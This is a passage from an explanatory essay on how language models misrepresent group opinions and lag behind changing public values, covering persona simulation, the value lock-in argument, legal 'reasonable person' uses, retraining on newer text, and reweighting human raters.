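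*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found that when GPT-4o-mini received full descriptions of partisan Americans, every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Removing details from the descriptions made the simulated partisans less extreme, but also made the gap between the parties smaller than in reality.

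According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated American parties are too far apart and their members too alike, even when random variation is added to the answers. Giving each simulated person stable differences from others in the same party worked better. The direction of the error can also depend on the model. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), some models created social networks that separated Democrats and Republicans too strongly, while others mainly gave people too little contact with Republicans.

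Differences between groups disappear when a model gives the same answer for every group. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found that models produced claims that differed between groups on only 15 percent of political questions. For example, their claims supported a government's right to keep public areas under video surveillance for every group simulated.

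High accuracy can hide this kind of flattening. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, asked models to answer as Chinese survey respondents on whether rich people deserve better medical care. Qwen2.5 correctly predicted the answers of 55 percent of low-income respondents, compared with 11 to 14 percent for three other models. But it gave the same answer for 99.89 percent of low-income respondents and 96.15 percent of respondents without a degree. It predicted the group's most common view and missed nearly all the disagreement within the group.

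Role-play of this kind would also be a poor way to track groups whose opinions are diverging. If support for a policy rose from 52 to 70 percent among young women and fell from 48 to 30 percent among young men, the gap would grow from 4 to 40 points. A model that gave each group's most common answer would show a gap of 100 points both before and after. A prompt about young men also combines two characteristics, age and gender, and *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) describes models as having "a budget of one to two dimensions" for such combinations.

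Models predict the answers of some types of groups less accurately than others. *SimBench* compared models' accuracy for the general public with their accuracy for particular groups, on questions where the groups differed most. Accuracy fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious people are, 5.0 for political groups, 1.5 for age groups and 1.2 for gender groups. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews a study in which models described what it is like to have a certain identity. Their answers were closer to what outsiders expected of a group than to what its members wrote.

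Naming a group in the prompt does not reliably bring a model's answers closer to that group's. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. Most models improved a little for every group, so the groups they had matched worst were usually still matched less well than others. In the 2024 age study, telling ChatGPT to answer as an American of a certain age brought no improvement in 8 of the 13 categories, though it did help on some individual questions, such as how often people get their news from the radio.

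Asking a model to estimate what percentage of a group would give each answer works better than having it role-play members of the group. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested both methods with GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions and 20 groups. The estimates were closer to the real answers in 77 percent of cases. Role-played answers varied far too little, while the estimated answers varied slightly too much. The estimates were equally accurate for men and women but less accurate for conservatives.

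Another option is to train a model on a group's own writing. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested OpinionGPT, whose developers had trained separate versions on Reddit posts by different groups. These versions matched the groups' answers to single questions better than role-play did, but neither method reproduced the correlations between people's answers to different questions. This approach is also limited by the source of the text, since OpinionGPT's posts by "old people" came from a forum where anyone born in 1980 or earlier counts as old.

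Post-training a model on one group's answers can make it worse at representing other groups. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models on the majority answers of one group at a time, such as very liberal Democrats. On new political questions, the models' default answers favoured that group 93 percent of the time, and their success at adopting a requested perspective fell to 31 percent. Further training in recognising the groups' positions raised this to 66 percent but changed the default answers little, as they still favoured the original group 90 percent of the time.

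## Should a model's values be updated and reweighted, and how?

Even a developer who could give a model any values would have to choose whose values to use, and from which year. Matching current public opinion is only one possible aim, and a remedy that serves one aim can undermine another. For example, training on the newest text may bring a model closer to current opinion, but it also exposes the model to swings in opinion that the public reverses a year later.

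### What should the values match?

Matching a model's values to those of the current population has democratic appeal. No company has a mandate to settle whether abortion is acceptable, and today's public has a better claim to be heard than the people who happened to write web pages in 2015. Surveys also make it fairly easy to check how closely a model matches the public. But majorities can be badly wrong. Few Americans accepted same-sex relations in 1973, so a model that matched the public that year would have condemned them. It is also unclear which public a model should match when people in dozens of countries use it.

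A developer could instead try to match what a representative panel would think after hearing evidence and arguing with people who disagree. Most of the self-contradictory ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined did not reflect a settled opinion, and reflection might produce steadier answers. However, the panel's organisers choose the briefing material and the experts, so their views can shape the result. The panel's members may also end up disagreeing with the public they were meant to represent, and people who weren't there can reasonably ask why the panel's conclusions should count as theirs.

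There is also a case for keeping some lag. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a personal assistant that keeps an estimate of its user's values and closes a fixed fraction of the gap, λ, at each step:

new estimate = old estimate + λ × (user's values − old estimate)

If the user's values change at a steady rate, the estimate ends up trailing them by that rate divided by λ. The same rule can describe a model that follows public opinion. Acceptance of same-sex relations, for example, rose by 1.6 points a year between 1990 and 2018. On a question where opinion moves that fast, a model that closes a quarter of the gap each year (λ = 0.25) would end up 6.4 points, or four years, behind.

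Slow updating looks better on immigration. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans wanting less of it rose from 28 percent in 2020 to 55 percent in 2024, then fell to 30 percent in 2025. If the rise was steady, the slow model would have reached only 37 percent in 2024, missing most of the spike, but it would have peaked at 41 percent in 2025, 11 points too high. The main objection is that a developer has to choose λ before knowing which changes will last, as nobody knew in 2024, and a setting that filters out brief changes also slows the model's response to lasting ones.

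When groups disagree sharply, the average of their views can be a view that nobody holds. A model could instead explain each group's position in terms its members would accept, and say how common the position is. This works well for a user who wants to understand a debate, but not when the model has to make a single decision, such as whether to remove a post. Someone also has to choose the groups, and models that speak for a group tend to portray its members as more alike than they are.

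All of these aims rely on opinions, and an opinion isn't right just because many people hold it. The case against slavery was just as good when most people in a slave-holding society rejected it. A model could instead weigh the reasons on each side, as an ethics committee is supposed to. But the model learned what a good reason looks like from the same text and raters. If graduates wrote most of that text, the model may give too much weight to arguments in a graduate's style. People who disagree with its conclusion would also have no count of opinions to challenge it with.

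The right aim probably depends on the task. A forecast of public opinion should match what the public currently thinks, even if it is mistaken. The case for relying on reasons is stronger when a model takes its own stance on a moral question.

### The value lock-in argument

The worry that researchers raised in 2021 goes beyond models being out of date. They argued that models could slow down social change itself. Their argument has these premises:

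1. A model learns the norms that are common in its training text.
2. Developers stop collecting text on a certain date, and retraining a large model costs too much to do often.
3. Norms keep changing after that date. Writers stop calling every doctor "he", for instance, or a group reclaims a word that used to be an insult.
4. Many people use the model to write, search or moderate, which spreads the older norms.
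5. Some of the model's output ends up on the web, and developers train later models on it.

If all five hold, older norms last longer than they would have without the model, and movements to change them face more resistance.

The second premise is now the weakest, because developers often release models within about a year of finishing text collection. But a new model can still learn from old pages, because developers add new crawls to old ones. Retraining also doesn't help when a movement gets little coverage, since there is hardly any text about it to collect.

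The fourth premise has reasonable support. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reviews studies in which AI help made different people's writing, ideas and cultural style more alike. These studies show a common influence on what people write, but not that the influence is old-fashioned.

A simple calculation shows how much the fifth premise could add. Suppose that a model's training text is *A* years old on average, that models wrote a share *m* of it, and that their opinions were already *L* years old when they wrote. The average opinion in the text is then *A* + *m* × *L* years old. If each new model inherits that average, the lag settles at:

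*L* = *A* / (1 − *m*)

Visokay and colleagues estimate a share of 24 percent for web pages in August 2026. With text that is 6 years old, that share increases the lag to 7.9 years, and a share of 50 percent would increase it to 12. These figures are probably too high, because the 24 percent includes pages that AI only edited. On these assumptions, the loop makes the lag longer, but values can still change as long as people keep writing down new opinions of their own.

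### Would people stop changing their minds?

Permanent lock-in would therefore require models to influence what people believe, not just what is on the web. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen. A user holds an opinion, the developer trains the model on users' opinions, and the model repeats the opinion to the user. The user takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, and the developer then trains the model on the more confident opinion.

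In their mathematical version, *N* − 1 users and one model all try to estimate an unknown quantity. The model gives each user's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂. The group settles on a false answer if:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. This may be less alarming for a product with millions of users than it sounds, because Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The result also assumes that the question has a true answer, which users can get wrong. For moral questions, the finding that applies most easily is that confidence grows without justification.

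Tomašev and colleagues reach a more hopeful result about updating. In their model, the world changes steadily and people adapt to it, but each person's assistant pulls them back towards its estimate of their earlier values. With the default settings, people trail the world by 20 steps without an assistant and by 40 with one. If the assistant closes half of the gap between its estimate and the person's current values at each step, instead of a tenth, the lag falls from 40 steps to 24. Fast updating helps here because people keep learning from the world at a constant rate. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, once the loop is strong enough, confidence in the shared opinion grows until new evidence hardly counts.

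Neither model is a measurement, so Qiu and colleagues also analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in what users wrote about morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. If new training data caused this, frequent retraining would strengthen the loop instead of breaking it.

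The evidence for that is weak, however. Over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active individuals, all six of their analyses showed a decline after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They say they do not know why the drops occurred. People may use a new version for different tasks. The measure also tracks only which concepts people mention, so two users arguing opposite sides of the abortion debate could look the same.

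Experiments on people show that language models' influence does not always last and does not always entrench existing views. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's priorities towards personal concerns. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, cited by Tomašev and colleagues, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews another experiment, in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better.

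A longer lag is therefore a realistic risk, but permanent lock-in is still a hypothesis. The risk would grow if people wrote less of their own text or started treating a model's answer as evidence of what everyone thinks.

### A reasonable person made from old text

Courts might have a practical reason to treat a model's answer that way. American courts often have to decide what a reasonable person would have done or understood. In 1999 a federal judge dismissed a claim against PepsiCo, ruling that "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken a television advertisement as a real offer of a fighter jet for Pepsi points. The judge had no easy way to find out what the teenagers who saw the advertisement had thought.

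In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) proposes using language models as a cheap check on such intuitions. Arbel repeated three studies of ordinary people's legal judgements with leading models, in nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. In the original study of negligence, people judged someone who skipped a precaution much more harshly if 90 percent of others took it than if 10 percent did, and the precaution's cost hardly mattered. The models also put more weight on what others did than on cost, although legal textbooks emphasise cost.

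Another test, about hidden fees in a contract, bears on education because the original study had questioned both ordinary people and people with legal training. Five of the eight models came closer to the ordinary people, and the other three, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came closer to the people with legal training. This split could easily be chance. On average, the models rated the fees as less fair than ordinary people did.

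Arbel warns of a "democratic lag", in which models reflect past majorities rather than present ones, and asks whether a court in 2025 should rely on a model trained before the #MeToo movement. Such a model might underestimate how many people now regard a supervisor's remark as harassment. The three replications do not measure this lag, because each compares models with a single earlier study rather than with surveys from several years.

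The safeguards Arbel suggests would help only partly. Courts could note a model's cutoff date, but the opinions the model reflects may be much older. They could avoid using models on topics where attitudes are changing quickly, which is sensible but rules out many of the cases where a judge's intuition is least reliable. Developers could retrain the models, but retraining has the limits already described.

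The alternative to using a model may be even more out of date, though. When the US Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "made in the USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey that was 25 years old. A model whose text is 5 to 10 years old on average could be an improvement, provided it is accurate in other respects.

How much the lag matters also depends on the legal question. Whether a label would mislead ordinary shoppers is a question about people today, so an outdated answer is wrong. Whether a precaution was worth its cost, or whether a search violated someone's rights, depends partly or wholly on what people ought to do, so even a model that matched current opinion perfectly would not settle it. Arbel therefore wants courts to treat the models as one piece of evidence and let both sides challenge the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

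A simulated jury would need even more caution. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared the answers of real European survey respondents with those of models given the same characteristics. Those characteristics predicted about 19 percent of the variation in real people's answers, but 70 percent in Gemini's and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's. Reweighting the answers to match the population hardly changed these figures. A lawyer testing an argument on simulated jurors would see far more agreement among people of the same background than a real jury would show.

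### Newer text, dated text and search

The most direct remedy for old text is to leave it out. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) sorted a sample of 100 billion tokens from the FineWeb-Edu corpus by crawl date, and only 29 percent came from 2021 to 2024. A developer who dropped everything else would lose most of the text and still keep old pages that a recent crawl had picked up. Newer text can also make a model's average answer worse where the errors from lag and skew had been cancelling each other out.

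Faro and colleagues trained six small models, each on a different two years of text, and combined their predictions. For a question about 2018, the system ignored every model trained on text from later years. On a test of facts that change over time, this led to up to 15 percent fewer errors that drew on later knowledge. On general tests, the best combination scored 5.6 percent lower than a single model trained on all the text.

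The design excludes text from after the date a question concerns, but it keeps all the older text. For a question about today, all six models contribute, including the one trained on crawls from 2013 and 2014. A developer could give the newest model more weight, but Faro and colleagues tested factual knowledge and general ability, so the effect on values is unknown.

Training an existing model further on new text is cheaper than starting again. Apple's *TiC-LM* (2025) ran more than 150 experiments of this kind on successive web crawls. Models trained only on new crawls became much worse at predicting the older ones, and mixing some old text back in was essential to prevent this. That creates a dilemma for updating values, because the old text that preserves a model's knowledge of 2014 presumably also preserves the opinions of 2014.

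New text may also have less effect than one would expect. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) trained small models to label tweets, with and without some labelled examples from a later period, and tested them on tweets from that period. Without the later examples, performance was 4.5 points lower on detecting hate speech and 2.4 points lower on recognising names, but practically unchanged on judging whether a tweet was positive or negative.

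Recent labelled examples helped, but pretraining on unlabelled tweets from the later period made no consistent difference. On recognising names, the labelled examples improved scores by 3.5 percent for models pretrained on such tweets and by 3.8 percent for models that were not. On hate speech, the drop occurred even though every model's pretraining text covered the test period.

If values work the same way, new ratings and example answers would update a model more effectively than new web pages. This fits the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that example answers caused most of the change in models' values during post-training. But it is an extrapolation from small models and from tests that were mostly about names and events. Part of the drop on hate speech also came from a change in how common hateful tweets were.

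Letting a model search when it is used avoids retraining. A model that looks up the latest poll can report current support for same-sex marriage, whatever its training text contained. But search has not reliably improved predictions of public opinion, as the forecasts of Kamala Harris's favourability showed. Naming a year in the prompt also barely changed the estimates that Daryani and colleagues collected. Search alone can't update a model's stated stance either, because it returns new articles on both sides of a debate and the model's training still determines which side it favours.

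### Who rates, and how much each rating counts

Raters offer a more manageable target than the web, because a developer chooses them and can ask their age. The standard correction comes from opinion polling. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies it to raters by giving each person this weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the rater pool

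Suppose a pool has 1,000 raters and only 50 are over 65, although people over 65 make up 20 percent of the population.

| Group | Raters | Share of pool (%) | Share of population (%) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 50 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 95 | 80 | 0.84 |

The weighted pool now has the right balance of ages, but uneven weights make its average less precise. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise result:

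effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 50 × 16 plus 950 × 0.709, or about 1,474. Dividing the square of the first sum, one million, by 1,474 gives about 679. The 1,000 raters the developer paid therefore give an estimate about as precise as 679 equally weighted raters would.

The views of older people still rest on 50 individuals. If 60 percent of them prefer an answer, the margin of error is about 14 points. If all 50 came from one online panel and are unusually comfortable with technology, weighting makes that bias count four times as much. Recruiting 200 people over 65 from the start, which pollsters call stratified sampling, would halve the margin of error and make the weights unnecessary.

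In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) compared weighting raters with selecting them. Their data were the 57,750 usable comparisons that 1,394 people made in the PRISM conversations. They drew a panel of 145 of these people by lottery, with quotas that matched American adults on age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, employment and marital status. They then trained separate copies of a small Llama model on the panel's ratings alone, on everyone's ratings, and on everyone's ratings weighted by each person's chance of being picked for the panel.

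They judged the results using 75 rules for AI behaviour that Huang and colleagues had collected from about 1,000 Americans. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the models' answers. The panel's model beat the model trained on everyone's data in 61.8 percent of comparisons, although it was trained on only about a tenth of that data. The weighted version won only 52.0 percent.

The gap between the two results is puzzling, so it may be weaker support for choosing representative raters over correcting afterwards than it first appears. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version has the same training goal as the panel version does on average over many lotteries. If fair representation explained the panel's success, weighting should have achieved much of it too. They drew only one panel, and that draw may have been lucky. The panel's dataset was also smaller, so the model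 was trained on each comparison about 20 times instead of twice, but the ranking of the models stayed the same when they shortened the panel's training to allow for this.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. The quotas applied to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could meet its quotas for women and for young people even if nearly all the young people were women. That would matter a lot on a question where the views of young women and young men are diverging.

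### Why fixed weights go wrong

Even ratings from a perfectly balanced pool become outdated as public opinion changes. Suppose that 70 percent of the younger raters in the example and 40 percent of those over 65 support some practice. With the weights, the pool's average is 64 percent, the same as the public's. Five years later, support has dropped to 60 percent among younger people and hasn't changed among those over 65. Public support is now 56 percent, but the stored ratings still give 64.

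The developer could adjust the weights until the average was right, which would mean counting people over 65 as 47 percent of the public. But suppose that on another question with the same starting figures, the younger group hasn't moved and support among the older group has risen to 60 percent. Support among the whole public is then 68 percent. Applied to the starting figures, the original weights would give 64 percent and the adjusted weights 56 percent, so the adjustment would triple the error from 4 points to 12.

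Reweighting can correct each group's share of the pool, but it can't bring outdated opinions up to date. When opinions change faster in some groups than in others, the developer has to ask each group again, most often about the topics where opinion is changing fastest.

### Separate scores and written rules

Such updates would be easier if developers kept each group's ratings separate. They could then train a preference model (also called a reward model) for each group and replace only the outdated ones.

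The developer then has to decide how to combine the models' scores. Suppose younger people, who make up 80% of the population, score one answer 0.9 and another 0.6, while older people score them 0.2 and 0.5. Weighted by population, the first answer wins by 0.76 to 0.58. If the developer instead maximizes the score of the least satisfied group, the second wins by 0.5 to 0.2. Training a single preference model on everyone's ratings also involves a choice about how to weigh the groups, but that choice is hidden. Separate models, however, need enough ratings from every group, and 50 older raters would probably be too few.

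Written rules can replace many of the raters' choices, and the public can help write them. In a project by Huang and colleagues, participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. An online vote like this records which rules people accept, but it is not the same as the long discussion that the aim of reflection requires.

Rules have some advantages over ratings. They carry a date, outsiders can read and criticise them, and a developer can change a sentence in an afternoon without hiring anyone. A rule can also tell the model to stay neutral on a contested question, so that it no longer needs an up-to-date stance. But somebody must keep deciding which questions are contested as public opinion changes. Most rules also use words such as "harmful" or "respectful" without fully defining them. The model interprets these words using its training text and ratings, so it can apply even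 a rule written this year according to some of the old values.
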